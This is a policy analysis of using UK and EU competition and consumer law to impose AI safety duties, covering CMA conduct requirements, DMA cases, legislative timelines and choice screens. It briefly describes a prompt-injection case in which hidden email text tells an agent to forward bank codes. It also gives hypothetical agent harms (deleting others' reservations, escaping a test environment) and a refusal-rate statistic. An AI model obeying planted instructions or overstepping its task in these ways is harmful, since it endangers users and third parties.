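Authorities have applied their market-power rules to AI in a series of cases, which Malloch, Green and Rudra, of the law firm Linklaters, describe in a July 2026 survey. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp while it investigated a possible abuse of dominance. In July it concluded its two DMA proceedings about Google. Google must give rival assistants the same access to Android features that Gemini has, and share anonymised search data with other search engines and chatbots.

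The Commission is also investigating whether Google treats publishers unfairly by using their content in its AI products. The CMA has dealt with much the same problem through its first conduct requirements. UK and EU authorities reviewed several partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers under merger law and cleared them all without conditions.

On 30 October 2026, the day of the joint statement on agents, the CMA (2026) opened a competition-law investigation into whether Meta's terms unfairly harm news publishers. The CMA was using two laws on Meta within weeks of each other, one to protect the businesses that supply it with content and the other to protect the people who use its agent.

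| Action | Problem | Power used |
|---|---|---|
| CMA foundation model principles, 2023–24 | Competition, accountability and transparency in AI | None that binds companies |
| CMA guidance on agents, March 2026 | Agents that mislead customers or ignore their rights | Guidance on consumer law |
| CMA talks with Meta over Muse, November 2026 | Unfair terms, unclear risks and user control | Consumer law, informally |
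| Italian cases on DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI, 2025–26 | Poor warnings about false answers | Consumer law, with commitments |
| CMA requirements for Google search, June 2026 | Publishers' content in AI answers, fair ranking and data portability | SMS conduct requirements |
| Commission order on WhatsApp, June 2026 | Access for rival AI assistants | Abuse of dominance, interim measures |
| Commission decisions on Google, July 2026 | Access to Android and search data | DMA |
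| CMA investigation of Meta's terms, October 2026 | Treatment of news publishers | Competition law |

The closest thing to an exception is the CMA's requirement that Google explain how it checks its AI answers for accuracy, which was largely a response to publishers' concerns.

This record does not rule out using market-power rules to impose a safety duty. The CMA has had its new powers for less than two years and has not designated any firm for an AI assistant. But when it had a safety-related concern about Muse, it used the law that already applied to Meta. An SMS investigation would have taken months before the CMA could impose any requirements.

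### Consumer law and conduct requirements compared

| | Consumer law | SMS conduct requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any business that deals with consumers in the UK | A company the CMA has designated |
| What the CMA can require | Honest and sufficiently complete information, fair terms and professional care; an end to breaches; compensation | Rules written for one company, within thirteen permitted types |
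| When it applies | From the product's first day in the UK, though the CMA can enforce it only after suspecting a breach | After designation, consultation and a formal notice |
| Who is protected | People acting mainly outside their work | Users and potential users of the designated activity, including businesses |
| Can the CMA order a new test under section 69? | No, unless ministers go ahead with their proposed reform | Yes |

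The great advantage of consumer law is that it already applies to products the CMA has not designated, including ChatGPT, Anthropic's consumer products and any start-up's chatbot. Asking for accuracy figures might also be easier to justify under consumer law than it was in Google's case, because the CMA could use guidance to ask every supplier for the same information.

Conduct requirements are better than consumer law at making a company do something specific. Suppose the CMA wants a company to display its AI assistant's error rate on medical questions on the sign-up page. It could require this directly through a conduct requirement. Under consumer law, it would generally have to show that leaving out the figure was likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the company could reply that a plain warning was enough. The Italian authority accepted warnings without figures.

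Conduct requirements also protect business customers. A hospital that buys an AI assistant for its doctors is not a consumer, so the CMA could not use consumer law to get the hospital better test results. Consumer law therefore leaves a large gap for Anthropic, most of whose customers are businesses. If one of those businesses built a chatbot for the public, the business itself would have to answer to the CMA for what the chatbot did.

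### How many of the six duties can consumer law impose?

Consumer law best supports the two publication duties, although it would not make developers publish a full safety framework or full set of results. A developer that publishes either must not mislead consumers with it. If it publishes nothing, the CMA could argue that it has omitted information consumers need, such as how often an agent makes a purchase by mistake. That argument would be much weaker for a forty-page plan for managing biological risks, because almost nobody would read it before signing up.

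The law supports testing indirectly. Traders must show professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of them, and the CMA's guidance treats testing as part of deploying an AI agent responsibly. A company that gave an untested AI agent access to its customers' bank accounts would be in a weak legal position. But the CMA would have to connect the missing test to a decision that consumers made, such as signing up or paying. That would be much harder for a test that checked whether a model would help someone make nerve agents.

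Serious incidents raise a similar problem. If an agent began leaking passwords and its supplier kept quiet while people continued to use it, the supplier might well be withholding information they needed. It would have to warn its customers, but no general rule of consumer law would make it report the incident to the CMA or AISI. If an agent escaped from a laboratory's test environment, consumer law might never require the laboratory to tell anyone.

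Consumer law offers outside testers very little. Its rules on unfair terms could help someone who tests an assistant's safeguards at home, but a professional researcher is not acting as a consumer, and nobody has a consumer right to examine an unreleased model.

The CMA also has no general power under consumer law to make a developer withhold a dangerous model. It can order a company to stop an unfair practice. For example, if Meta falsely advertised that Muse always asked before spending money, Meta would have to correct the advertisement or the agent, and might suspend the feature in the meantime. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes safety one aspect of the quality people can expect from digital content they pay for. But the usual remedy for poor quality is a repair or some money back for the customer, and everyone else could go on using the model.

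### People who are not customers

These limits all arise because consumer law regulates the relationship between a trader and a consumer, and most of its tests concern what the trader told the consumer or how it treated them. Suppose a man asks his AI agent to get a table at a full restaurant, and the agent breaks into the restaurant's booking system and deletes someone else's reservation. The man may have a complaint if the supplier never warned him this could happen, but the restaurant and the people who lost their table have no such complaint, because they did not buy or use the agent.

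A developer that truthfully warns customers that its model can help people design pathogens has not misled them. The warning can therefore end the CMA's case, but it does not protect the people a customer might infect.

Some other laws also protect people who are not a company's customers. The ICO told Meta that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. Someone whose messages are in a friend's inbox therefore has rights when the friend's agent reads them. American courts have also let the FTC protect non-customers from unfair practices. Loosemore identifies another gap in Britain, where the four regulators concentrated on consumers and the government had not yet said how agents should use public services on people's behalf.

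Measures that a company adopts for its customers can also protect other people. An agent that asks for approval before it sends an email is less likely to send abuse to a stranger, and a model that makes fewer things up is less likely to defame someone. But this protection depends on which measures the supplier chooses. If it made an agent safer for its owner by having it pass all the risk in a deal to the other party, the CMA would have no grounds to object under consumer law unless that party was also a consumer whom the supplier had treated unfairly.

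## Would this route be faster than a new law?

Using conduct powers would be faster only for a company that the CMA has already designated, and only for the activity named in the designation. After designating Google in search, the CMA took less than eight months to move from public consultation to a binding duty. The whole process, including the earlier investigation, took 20 months. A California law covering every large frontier developer went from introduction to taking effect in just under 12 months.

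### The timetable in the Act

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gives the CMA nine months to decide whether to designate a company. The CMA can extend this to up to twelve months for special reasons, and further if the case is delayed because someone has not answered an information notice. It can consult on the designation and on conduct requirements at the same time, and it chooses when each requirement takes effect.

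If the CMA later suspects a breach, it has six months to investigate, with the same possible extensions. In the meantime it can make an interim order, for example to prevent significant damage.

Suppose the CMA opens an investigation into an AI assistant on 1 January 2027. The nine-month investigation period ends on 30 September. If the CMA has already consulted on a duty to publish evaluation results, it can impose the duty on 1 October 2027 with immediate effect. If the developer publishes nothing, the CMA can open a conduct investigation that day and must announce its findings by 31 March 2028. If the CMA extends both investigations by three months, the duty takes effect on 1 January 2028 and the findings are due by 30 September 2028.

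The CMA could lawfully finish sooner, since the Act sets only maximum periods. But it designated Google in search three days before the deadline.

The developer could also ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review the designation or the requirement. It would still have to comply while the case continued, unless the Tribunal ordered otherwise. A loss in the Tribunal can delay the CMA even if it later wins on appeal. In March 2023 the Tribunal ruled, under an older law, that the CMA had opened an inquiry into mobile browsers too late. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling eight months later, but the inquiry had stopped in the meantime.

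### How long the Google search case took

The CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services* and the notices that followed give these dates:

- **14 January 2025:** the CMA opens the investigation.
- **24 June 2025:** it proposes to designate Google.
- **10 October 2025:** it designates Google.
- **28 January 2026:** it consults on conduct requirements.
- **3 June 2026:** it imposes the publisher requirement.
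- **17 June 2026:** it imposes the requirements on fair ranking and data portability.
- **17 September 2026:** the data portability requirement takes effect.
- **3 December 2026:** most of the publisher requirement takes effect.
- **17 December 2026:** the fair ranking requirement takes effect.

The last part of the publisher requirement, which lets publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers, takes effect on 3 March 2027, almost 26 months after the CMA opened the case.

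The CMA could have saved some of this time by consulting on requirements in June 2025, alongside the proposed designation. Instead it published a "roadmap" of measures it might take, and consulted on the requirements seven months later. It might be able to skip the roadmap for a simple duty to publish a document, but it would probably need the time for a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, because it has little experience with the subject.

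The data portability requirement took effect first, even though the CMA imposed it two weeks after the publisher requirement. The CMA gave Google three months to comply, and said it could do so by offering UK users the tool it had already built for the DMA. Google had to develop new controls for the publisher requirement, and the CMA allowed six to nine months. A safety duty could be similarly quick if it only required a developer to publish in Britain what it already publishes elsewhere, but such a duty would add little.

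Google also began to change its product before it had to. During the consultation, it announced that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search, as the CMA records in its final decision. By August 2026 it was rolling out parts of the new controls, according to a CMA summary. A proposed requirement can therefore have an effect months before it becomes binding.

If the investigation that starts on 1 January 2027 goes at the same pace as Google's, the first duty will take effect in early September 2028. The CMA will then have until early March 2029 to find a first breach.

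The CMA could act sooner where it has already designated a firm. If it designates Microsoft on the last permitted day, 13 February 2027, and then takes as long to impose a first duty as it did with Google, Microsoft will face that duty in January 2028. The CMA could start consulting at once on a new duty for Google's AI answers in search, but even that could take more than eight months. It first consulted on its fourth Google requirement in January 2026 and on a revised version that September, and was still analysing the responses in late October.

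Voluntary commitments are faster still. Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* dates Apple and Google's app-store commitments to 10 February 2026, less than four months after the CMA designated their mobile platforms.

### How long the DMA took

The DMA has a shorter timetable because its duties are fixed. The European Commission designated the first gatekeepers in September 2023, and they had to comply by March 2024. It opened its first investigations later that month and fined Apple and Meta on 23 April 2025, 13 months after the companies first had to comply and more than 19 months after designation. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven such investigations, and four were still unfinished.

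The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, and gatekeepers first had to comply 39 months later. In Britain, ministers introduced the DMCC bill in April 2023, and Google's first duty took effect 41 months later. An authority that uses either regime today avoids most of that delay because the legislation is already in place, but the DMA's fixed list of duties includes none on dangerous capabilities.

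### How long AI laws have taken

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, without specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added these duties during negotiations and agreed on the main points of the law in December 2023. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

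State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 in January 2025 and added most of the duties on developers that July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

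SB 53 was a second attempt. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from the introduction of the first bill, California took almost 23 months to bring a law into effect.

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced New York's **RAISE Act** in March 2025, the legislature passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, 22 months after Bores introduced it. Before signing, Hochul negotiated amendments that brought its scope and duties close to those of SB 53 and removed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

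Both states therefore legislated fairly quickly on publishing and reporting, but not on withholding a dangerous model. SB 1047, which would also have restricted the release of such models, did not become law. Legislators have found a duty to withhold the hardest to pass, and it is also the duty that the CMA almost certainly cannot impose.

**The US Congress.** In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers put advanced models through a federal testing programme before deploying them. Congress has not passed it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three newer proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would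 not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will then have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

### The missing UK bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the plan in more cautious terms. More than 28 months later, ministers have not introduced a bill.

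Ministers changed their position several times in 2026. In March the AI minister saw no need to give AISI statutory powers. By September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

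On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced no AI bill but offered AISI's help to companies that wanted independent evaluations. A week later, the business secretary rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, warning that a UK law could lead to Britain losing access to new models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

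Some evidence supports this concern. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But the UK had no frontier AI law at the time, so legislation cannot be the only cause. If a testing law might put developers off, a CMA requirement to run the same tests might too.

The government is closer to getting new powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As Smith explains, a developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. MPs held their first main debate on the bill on 6 January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and it reached the House of Lords by June. On 19 October, ministers tabled the clause on inspecting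 and testing AI systems, but Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Parliament can move much faster in an emergency. In April 2025 it passed, in a single day, a law letting ministers take control of British Steel's blast furnaces. That supports the AI minister's claim that the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong. But the steel law was short and dealt with an industry that officials understood. An emergency AI law would also come after the harm it was meant to prevent.

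### The routes compared

| Route | Start | First duty takes effect | Months | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New UK designation, on the Act's timetable | 1 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 9 | First breach finding by 31 March 2028 |
| New UK designation, at the pace of the Google case | 1 January 2027 | Early September 2028 | 20 | First breach finding by early March 2029 |
| Google search, from opening the case | 14 January 2025 | 17 September 2026 | 20 | No known breach finding |
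| Google search, from consulting on requirements | 28 January 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 8 | No known breach finding |
| DMA, from designation | September 2023 | March 2024 | 6 | First fines in April 2025 |
| DMA, from proposal | December 2020 | March 2024 | 39 | First fines in April 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | Commission's powers began in August 2026 |
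| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| UK AI bill | July 2024 | None | 28 so far | None |
| UK cyber bill clause | October 2026 | Depends on secondary legislation | Unknown | Sanctions proposed |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's US bill | September 2025 | None | 14 so far | None |

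For a company without SMS, the CMA might not save any time. The DMCC bill took 13 months to become law, and its digital markets part took effect seven months later. If ministers introduced an AI bill on 1 January 2027 and it moved at the same pace, its duties would apply in early September 2028. The CMA's first duty would take effect at the same time if the CMA matched the pace of the Google case. The AI bill could also cover OpenAI, Anthropic and every other large developer at once, whereas the CMA would have to investigate them one by one.

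That comparison favours the bill because it leaves out the time officials would need to draft it, and ministers show little sign of wanting one. The CMA's main advantage is that its board can decide to open an SMS investigation without waiting for ministers or parliamentary time.

### Rules and model releases

Between January and October 2025, while the CMA was investigating Google, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly eight to twelve weeks apart. At that rate, a developer would release about eight models in the 20 months the CMA needed to bring in its first duty.

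The delay matters less for a duty that applies to a service than for a decision about a particular model. If the CMA required a company to publish evaluation results for every new model in its assistant, the delay would occur once, and the rule would then cover later releases. The publisher requirement already works this way. Google announced a major update to its AI search features on 19 May 2026, two weeks before the CMA imposed the requirement, and the CMA said it would apply to those changes anyway.

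A requirement that lists specific tests would be slow to update, because the CMA would have to consult again before changing the list. If this took eight months, the developer could release three more models in that time. The CMA could reduce the delay by writing the requirement in terms of outcomes, such as "current good practice" in testing, but the developer could then dispute what that meant.

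Neither route would be fast enough to stop a single dangerous release. If AISI found a serious flaw two weeks before launch, the government would need an existing power that an official could use within days. The Commission has such a power under the AI Act, but the CMA does not.

### Would a stopgap help or delay a law?

Supporters of using the CMA in the meantime can argue that Parliament would learn from a modest duty what to put in a later law. Competition policy offers some evidence for this. Before proposing the DMA, the Commission set up an expert group, which concluded that ordinary competition law needed a new tool alongside it. The German case against Facebook then helped to shape the DMA's ban on combining personal data.

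AI legislation has developed in a similar way. Companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before California made them compulsory, and New York then borrowed much of California's text. A conduct requirement could add useful evidence through compliance reports. Google, for example, must submit and publish one every six months for the first year of the publisher requirement. Parliament could learn from similar reports on evaluation results which tests customers used and how much those tests cost to run.

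The argument against a stopgap is that it lets ministers put off legislation. AISI's voluntary arrangements with companies may have had this effect in Britain. In the United States, the White House similarly obtained voluntary commitments in 2023, and Congress still has not passed a frontier safety law.

But neither example proves that the stopgap caused the delay. Pressure for a UK law has continued despite AISI's work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of gaps in November 2026. On 1 December, campaigners and academics called for an AI bill in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). They complained that ministers had missed a 14 November deadline to answer another parliamentary committee. Ministers say they are resisting a law because they fear losing access to foreign models, and that fear would remain whether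 or not the CMA acted.

The evidence that early rules inform later ones is therefore somewhat stronger, though most of it comes from rules made for the same purpose as the law that followed. A CMA requirement would have a different purpose and would probably apply first to Google or Microsoft. Parliament could learn a good deal from it about publishing test results, but almost nothing about pre-release testing at OpenAI or Anthropic. The risk of delay would be greatest if ministers presented this narrow duty as a substitute for the bill. The CMA could make that harder by stating, when it imposed the duty, which developers and dangers the duty did not cover.

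## Can competition duties and safety duties conflict?

Competition duties and safety duties can conflict. Competition duties mostly make a powerful company open something up, such as a phone's features, a store of data or a list of default options. Some safety duties require a company to restrict access, for example by keeping an insecure product away from people's messages and bank accounts. EU and UK law can usually accommodate both, because a company may restrict access for security reasons if it can justify the restriction. The conflict is harder to resolve when the people at risk are not anyone's customers, since competing for customers gives developers little reason to protect them.

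### Opening a phone to rival AI agents

An AI agent booking a taxi on a phone may need to read the screen, open another app, see the user's location and press buttons. Google can give Gemini this access on Android because it controls both. The Commission's July 2026 decision confirmed that Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Google to give rival assistants the same access, free of charge.

Deep access also makes an agent's flaws more dangerous. In a "prompt injection" attack, someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. An email might contain an instruction, in white type, for any AI agent to forward the user's latest bank codes. An agent confined to its own app can do little to carry out that instruction, but one that can read every message and press every button can obey it.

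Article 6(7) therefore lets the gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant or features, as long as it justifies them. Google might require every agent to ask for approval before sending money and to pass a published test of resistance to hidden instructions. It could defend those conditions fairly easily if Gemini had to meet them too. A rule that barred all outside agents from reading the screen but let Gemini read it would probably fail, because an approval step might protect users just as well.

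The proviso covers little beyond the integrity of the platform. A rival agent that helps its owner plan a biological attack does not stop the phone from working properly, so the proviso would not let Google exclude it. Google would have to ask the Commission for an exemption on grounds of public security under Article 10.

Rivals often suspect that security arguments are a pretext. In December 2024 Apple complained that Meta had made 15 requests under the DMA for access to Apple's technology, and warned that granting them all could let Meta read people's messages and see their photos. Meta replied that Apple invokes privacy whenever someone accuses it of anticompetitive behaviour. The US Justice Department, which sued Apple that year, called the company's privacy and security arguments an "elastic shield".

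Courts and authorities have sometimes disagreed with the sceptics. In 2023 a US appeals court accepted that Apple's control over iPhone apps had real security and privacy benefits. Two years later, the trial judge in the same dispute found that Apple had designed warning screens to discourage people from paying outside its App Store. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over its rules on app tracking. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate.

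The French case suggests that an authority can assess a security measure without determining the company's motive. It can check whether the company's own product follows the same rule and whether a milder rule would work. For AI agents, this means running the same attacks on several agents and comparing the results. The CMA could order such a test under section 69 of the DMCC Act if it were considering a similar access requirement. A competition case could therefore give the CMA a lawful reason to test an agent's security, which it would otherwise often lack.

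### AI assistants on Google's choice screens

A choice screen is a list from which people pick their default search service. The CMA's *User choice conduct requirement*, a draft published in January 2026, would have made Google show one on Android phones and in its Chrome browser. To appear on it, a service had to:

- handle the full range of uses of a general search engine by searching the web;
- provide the experience people expect when they use a search box;
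- count as a general search service in the eyes of a significant proportion of UK users;
- have general search at the core of its operation and marketing.

None of these criteria mentioned security. OpenAI objected that the criteria reflected a traditional idea of search and could exclude chatbots that also search the web. But publishers' groups and a technology trade association argued that AI services should not appear on the screen at all, because the CMA had left Gemini out of Google's designation (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*).

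The CMA largely sided with OpenAI. On 23 September it published a revised proposal, citing changes Google had made to its search service and the growing number of people who search with AI assistants. Assistants could now qualify if they met criteria on general search, technical matters and security. CMA (2026) added that every provider on the screen would have to attribute publishers' content fairly, so that people could find the original source. *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* (Koopman, 2026) stressed that no assistant was guaranteed a place.

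Google would assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA. If more than 12 services qualified, the screen would show the five most popular and seven chosen at random, and users could still look up the others. People could try a service for at least a week before committing to it.

About 30 organisations responded, including Microsoft, Mozilla, Samsung and several news publishers, according to Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*. The CMA published the responses in October, and EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) summarises three of them:

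- **Google** argued that AI assistants fall outside the activity for which it has SMS. It also said that they could push rival search engines off the screen and reduce the traffic that publishers receive.
- **OpenAI** supported letting assistants qualify, but objected to giving Google discretion over applications from its potential competitors. It asked for clearer rules and prompt oversight by the CMA.
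- **DuckDuckGo**, a small search company, objected to how Google would allocate the places. For the first six months, Google would measure popularity by downloads from its app store, and people download AI apps for many purposes besides search.

If 25 services qualify, 20 of them would compete for the seven random places and each would appear on only 35% of screens, which illustrates DuckDuckGo's concern about places. Rijo (2026) also reports, in *DuckDuckGo says UK choice screen plan leaves 30 million Android phones out*, that the company considers the whole package weaker than both the January version and what Google already does in the EU. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026.

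### Could a place on the screen carry safety conditions?

The proposal already requires companies to meet a security standard before they can benefit from a competition remedy. The CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary* records that a trade association asked whether the criteria would cover security and consumer protection, and was told that such factors could probably form part of them.

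This approach could reach developers that the CMA has not designated. The conduct requirement binds only Google, so the CMA could not use it to give orders to OpenAI or fine the company. But the CMA can tell Google to list only services that meet a condition, and OpenAI can then decide whether to meet that condition to get a place on the screen.

The condition would still have to fit the requirement's legal basis. The January draft relied on the open choices objective and on type (2)(e), which covers options and default settings. A condition that an assistant resist prompt injection would fit well. A duty to publish the assistant's error rate might also fit well, perhaps through the screen that the draft required Google to show beforehand to explain each service's main features. A condition about weapons tests would conflict with the improper-purpose rule, as it would in any other conduct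 requirement.

Strict conditions could also defeat the remedy. OpenAI might decide it does not need a place on the screen, since millions of people already use ChatGPT, and a small search company might be unable to afford the tests. Google would then face fewer rivals on the screen, and nobody would be safer if Google's own AI answers did not have to meet the same standard.

Google's role as assessor makes this worse. A vague criterion such as "adequate safety" would give Google a legitimate-sounding reason to reject a competitor. The January draft required Google to select providers "by reference only to" the listed criteria, which would have stopped it from inventing its own safety tests. The CMA could reduce the risk further by accepting a report from an independent security auditor as proof, and by deciding disputes itself.

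### Safety as a defence under section 29

Suppose the CMA required Google to give rival agents access to Android in the UK, and Google blocked one of them for security reasons. If the CMA opened an investigation, Google could invoke the "countervailing benefits exemption" in section 29 of the DMCC Act. The CMA must close the case if Google persuades it that five conditions are met:

1. The conduct benefits users or potential users of the designated activity.
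2. Those benefits outweigh any actual or likely harm to competition from the breach.
3. The benefits could not be realised without the conduct.
4. The conduct is proportionate to the benefits.
5. The conduct does not eliminate or prevent effective competition.

Google would have a good case if researchers had shown that a hidden instruction on a web page made the agent send people's contacts to strangers, and if Google blocked the agent only until its developer fixed the flaw. Android users would benefit, milder steps might not work in the meantime, and other agents would still compete with Gemini. If Google blocked every outside agent indefinitely, it would probably fail the third condition, because an approval step could prevent much of the harm, and it would almost certainly fail the fifth.

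Section 29 is a riskier defence than the DMA's proviso, which is part of the duty itself. A company that relies on section 29 has to act first and justify itself once the CMA is investigating. The CMA could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a security exception into the requirement.

Only benefits to users and potential users count towards the exemption, so Google could not defend a restriction by showing that it protected people as members of the public.

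Section 29 could also weaken a safety duty. A developer that refused to publish its evaluation results because attackers might exploit them could argue that secrecy protected its users. The second condition would be easy to meet, since withholding the results of a weapons-related evaluation does little harm to competition.

### Does competition speed up a dangerous race?

A more general objection is that competition makes AI less safe, because a developer racing a rival has a reason to cut testing short. A competition authority that helps more companies reach customers might then increase the pressure on all of them to do so.

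*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, turned this argument into a simple mathematical model. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins the race, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. Suppose team A has a skill of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, while team B has a skill of 0.7 and chooses 0.5. Team B wins by 0.2 to 0.1, even though it is less skilled, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

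In the model, more teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Better information about the other teams' capabilities can also increase it. This complicates the case for a duty to publish evaluation results, since a developer that learns it is slightly behind may decide to take more risks. But the model assumes that one winner gains an enormous prize, whereas developers today sell competing products and can lose customers through a bad release.

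Some direct evidence suggests that competition affects how much safety work developers do. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess new models, compared with months previously. The same month, OpenAI said in its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Neither example shows that competition has caused a serious accident.

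Supporters of competition reply that a market dominated by one developer would be more dangerous. A company with no serious rival could ignore complaints and hide its safety failures. If most hospitals and banks relied on its model, one flaw could affect them all at once, and a company that alone controlled a very powerful system might be able to use it against a government. Having several developers also lets customers who care about accuracy compare models and switch. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes.

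Studies of other industries help show when each side is right. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied English hospitals after a 2006 reform gave patients more choice between them. Death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in the United States. Garages with more local competitors were more likely to pass a car, apparently because drivers took their business elsewhere when a garage failed their cars.

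The difference probably arises from who suffers when quality is poor. Patients want to survive, so a hospital can attract them by being safer, whereas drivers taking an emissions test want a pass certificate, and other people breathe the fumes. For AI, this suggests that competition will tend to improve reliability, privacy and security, which customers want, but will do little to prevent weapons misuse and may make it worse. Stronger competition is therefore a poor substitute for safety duties that protect the public.

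The risk that competition duties will speed up the AI race does not mean authorities should leave dominant companies alone. Most of the duties they have imposed concern how AI reaches customers. A choice screen might win OpenAI some users from Google, but OpenAI would be racing Google and Anthropic anyway. A duty to share a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be more serious because it would give rivals the dangerous capability itself.

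### When competition law deters cooperation

Developers could escape the race by agreeing not to cut their testing, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines this problem under US law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

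Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation, including testing each other's models and sharing incident reports, would probably survive this analysis. Sharing release dates or pricing plans along the way would be riskier. The greatest difficulty is an agreement to pause development, because it restricts output. He applies the law to four versions of a pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

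| Version | How it works | US antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails its tests | High, because courts may treat it as an output restriction |
| Shared auditor | Each developer agrees separately with one auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
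| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

Legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating on safety even when they would win in court. Anthropic told the US government in 2024 that regulators should issue guidance on which safety cooperation is allowed. Instead, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that December. New guidelines would not remove the risk entirely, because private companies and individuals can also sue, and they bring most US antitrust cases.

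Congress addressed a similar problem in a 1993 law on joint research and production, which makes courts apply the rule of reason to research ventures and limits damages to the actual loss if the participants notify the authorities. The law would probably cover joint work on tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict a product's marketing or distribution. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review. He also favours an exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 law that let companies exchange information about cyber threats.

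The CMA's October 2023 guidance on environmental agreements is a useful British precedent. In it, the CMA explains how competitors can cooperate on sustainability, invites them to discuss their plans with it, and says it does not expect to fine those who do so openly. For agreements on climate change, the CMA will also count benefits to all UK consumers, not just those who buy the products concerned. The CMA cannot make protecting people who never use a developer's model the purpose of a conduct requirement, but similar guidance on AI safety could let it count that protection as a benefit when it assesses an agreement. Such guidance would need no designation or new Act, but it could only permit cooperation, not compel it.

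### Would a conduct requirement remove the risk?

If the CMA orders a company to publish its test results, the company complies alone, so it makes no agreement with a rival that competition law could ban. If companies did need an agreement to comply, the Competition Act 1998 exempts agreements to the extent that they are made to meet a legal requirement.

The protection would extend only as far as the requirement's wording. Suppose the CMA told Google and Microsoft to follow "current good practice" in testing, and their staff met to decide what that meant. They would be fairly safe in settling on a common method for measuring prompt injection. But if they also agreed that neither would release a model before the spring, they would have no defence for that agreement, because the requirement did not compel it. The CMA could reduce the temptation to make such agreements by specifying the tests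 itself after a public consultation.

A UK requirement would not necessarily protect a company in an American court either. US judges sometimes excuse conduct that a foreign government has compelled, but they apply this defence narrowly, and a UK duty would hardly justify an agreement about releases in the United States.

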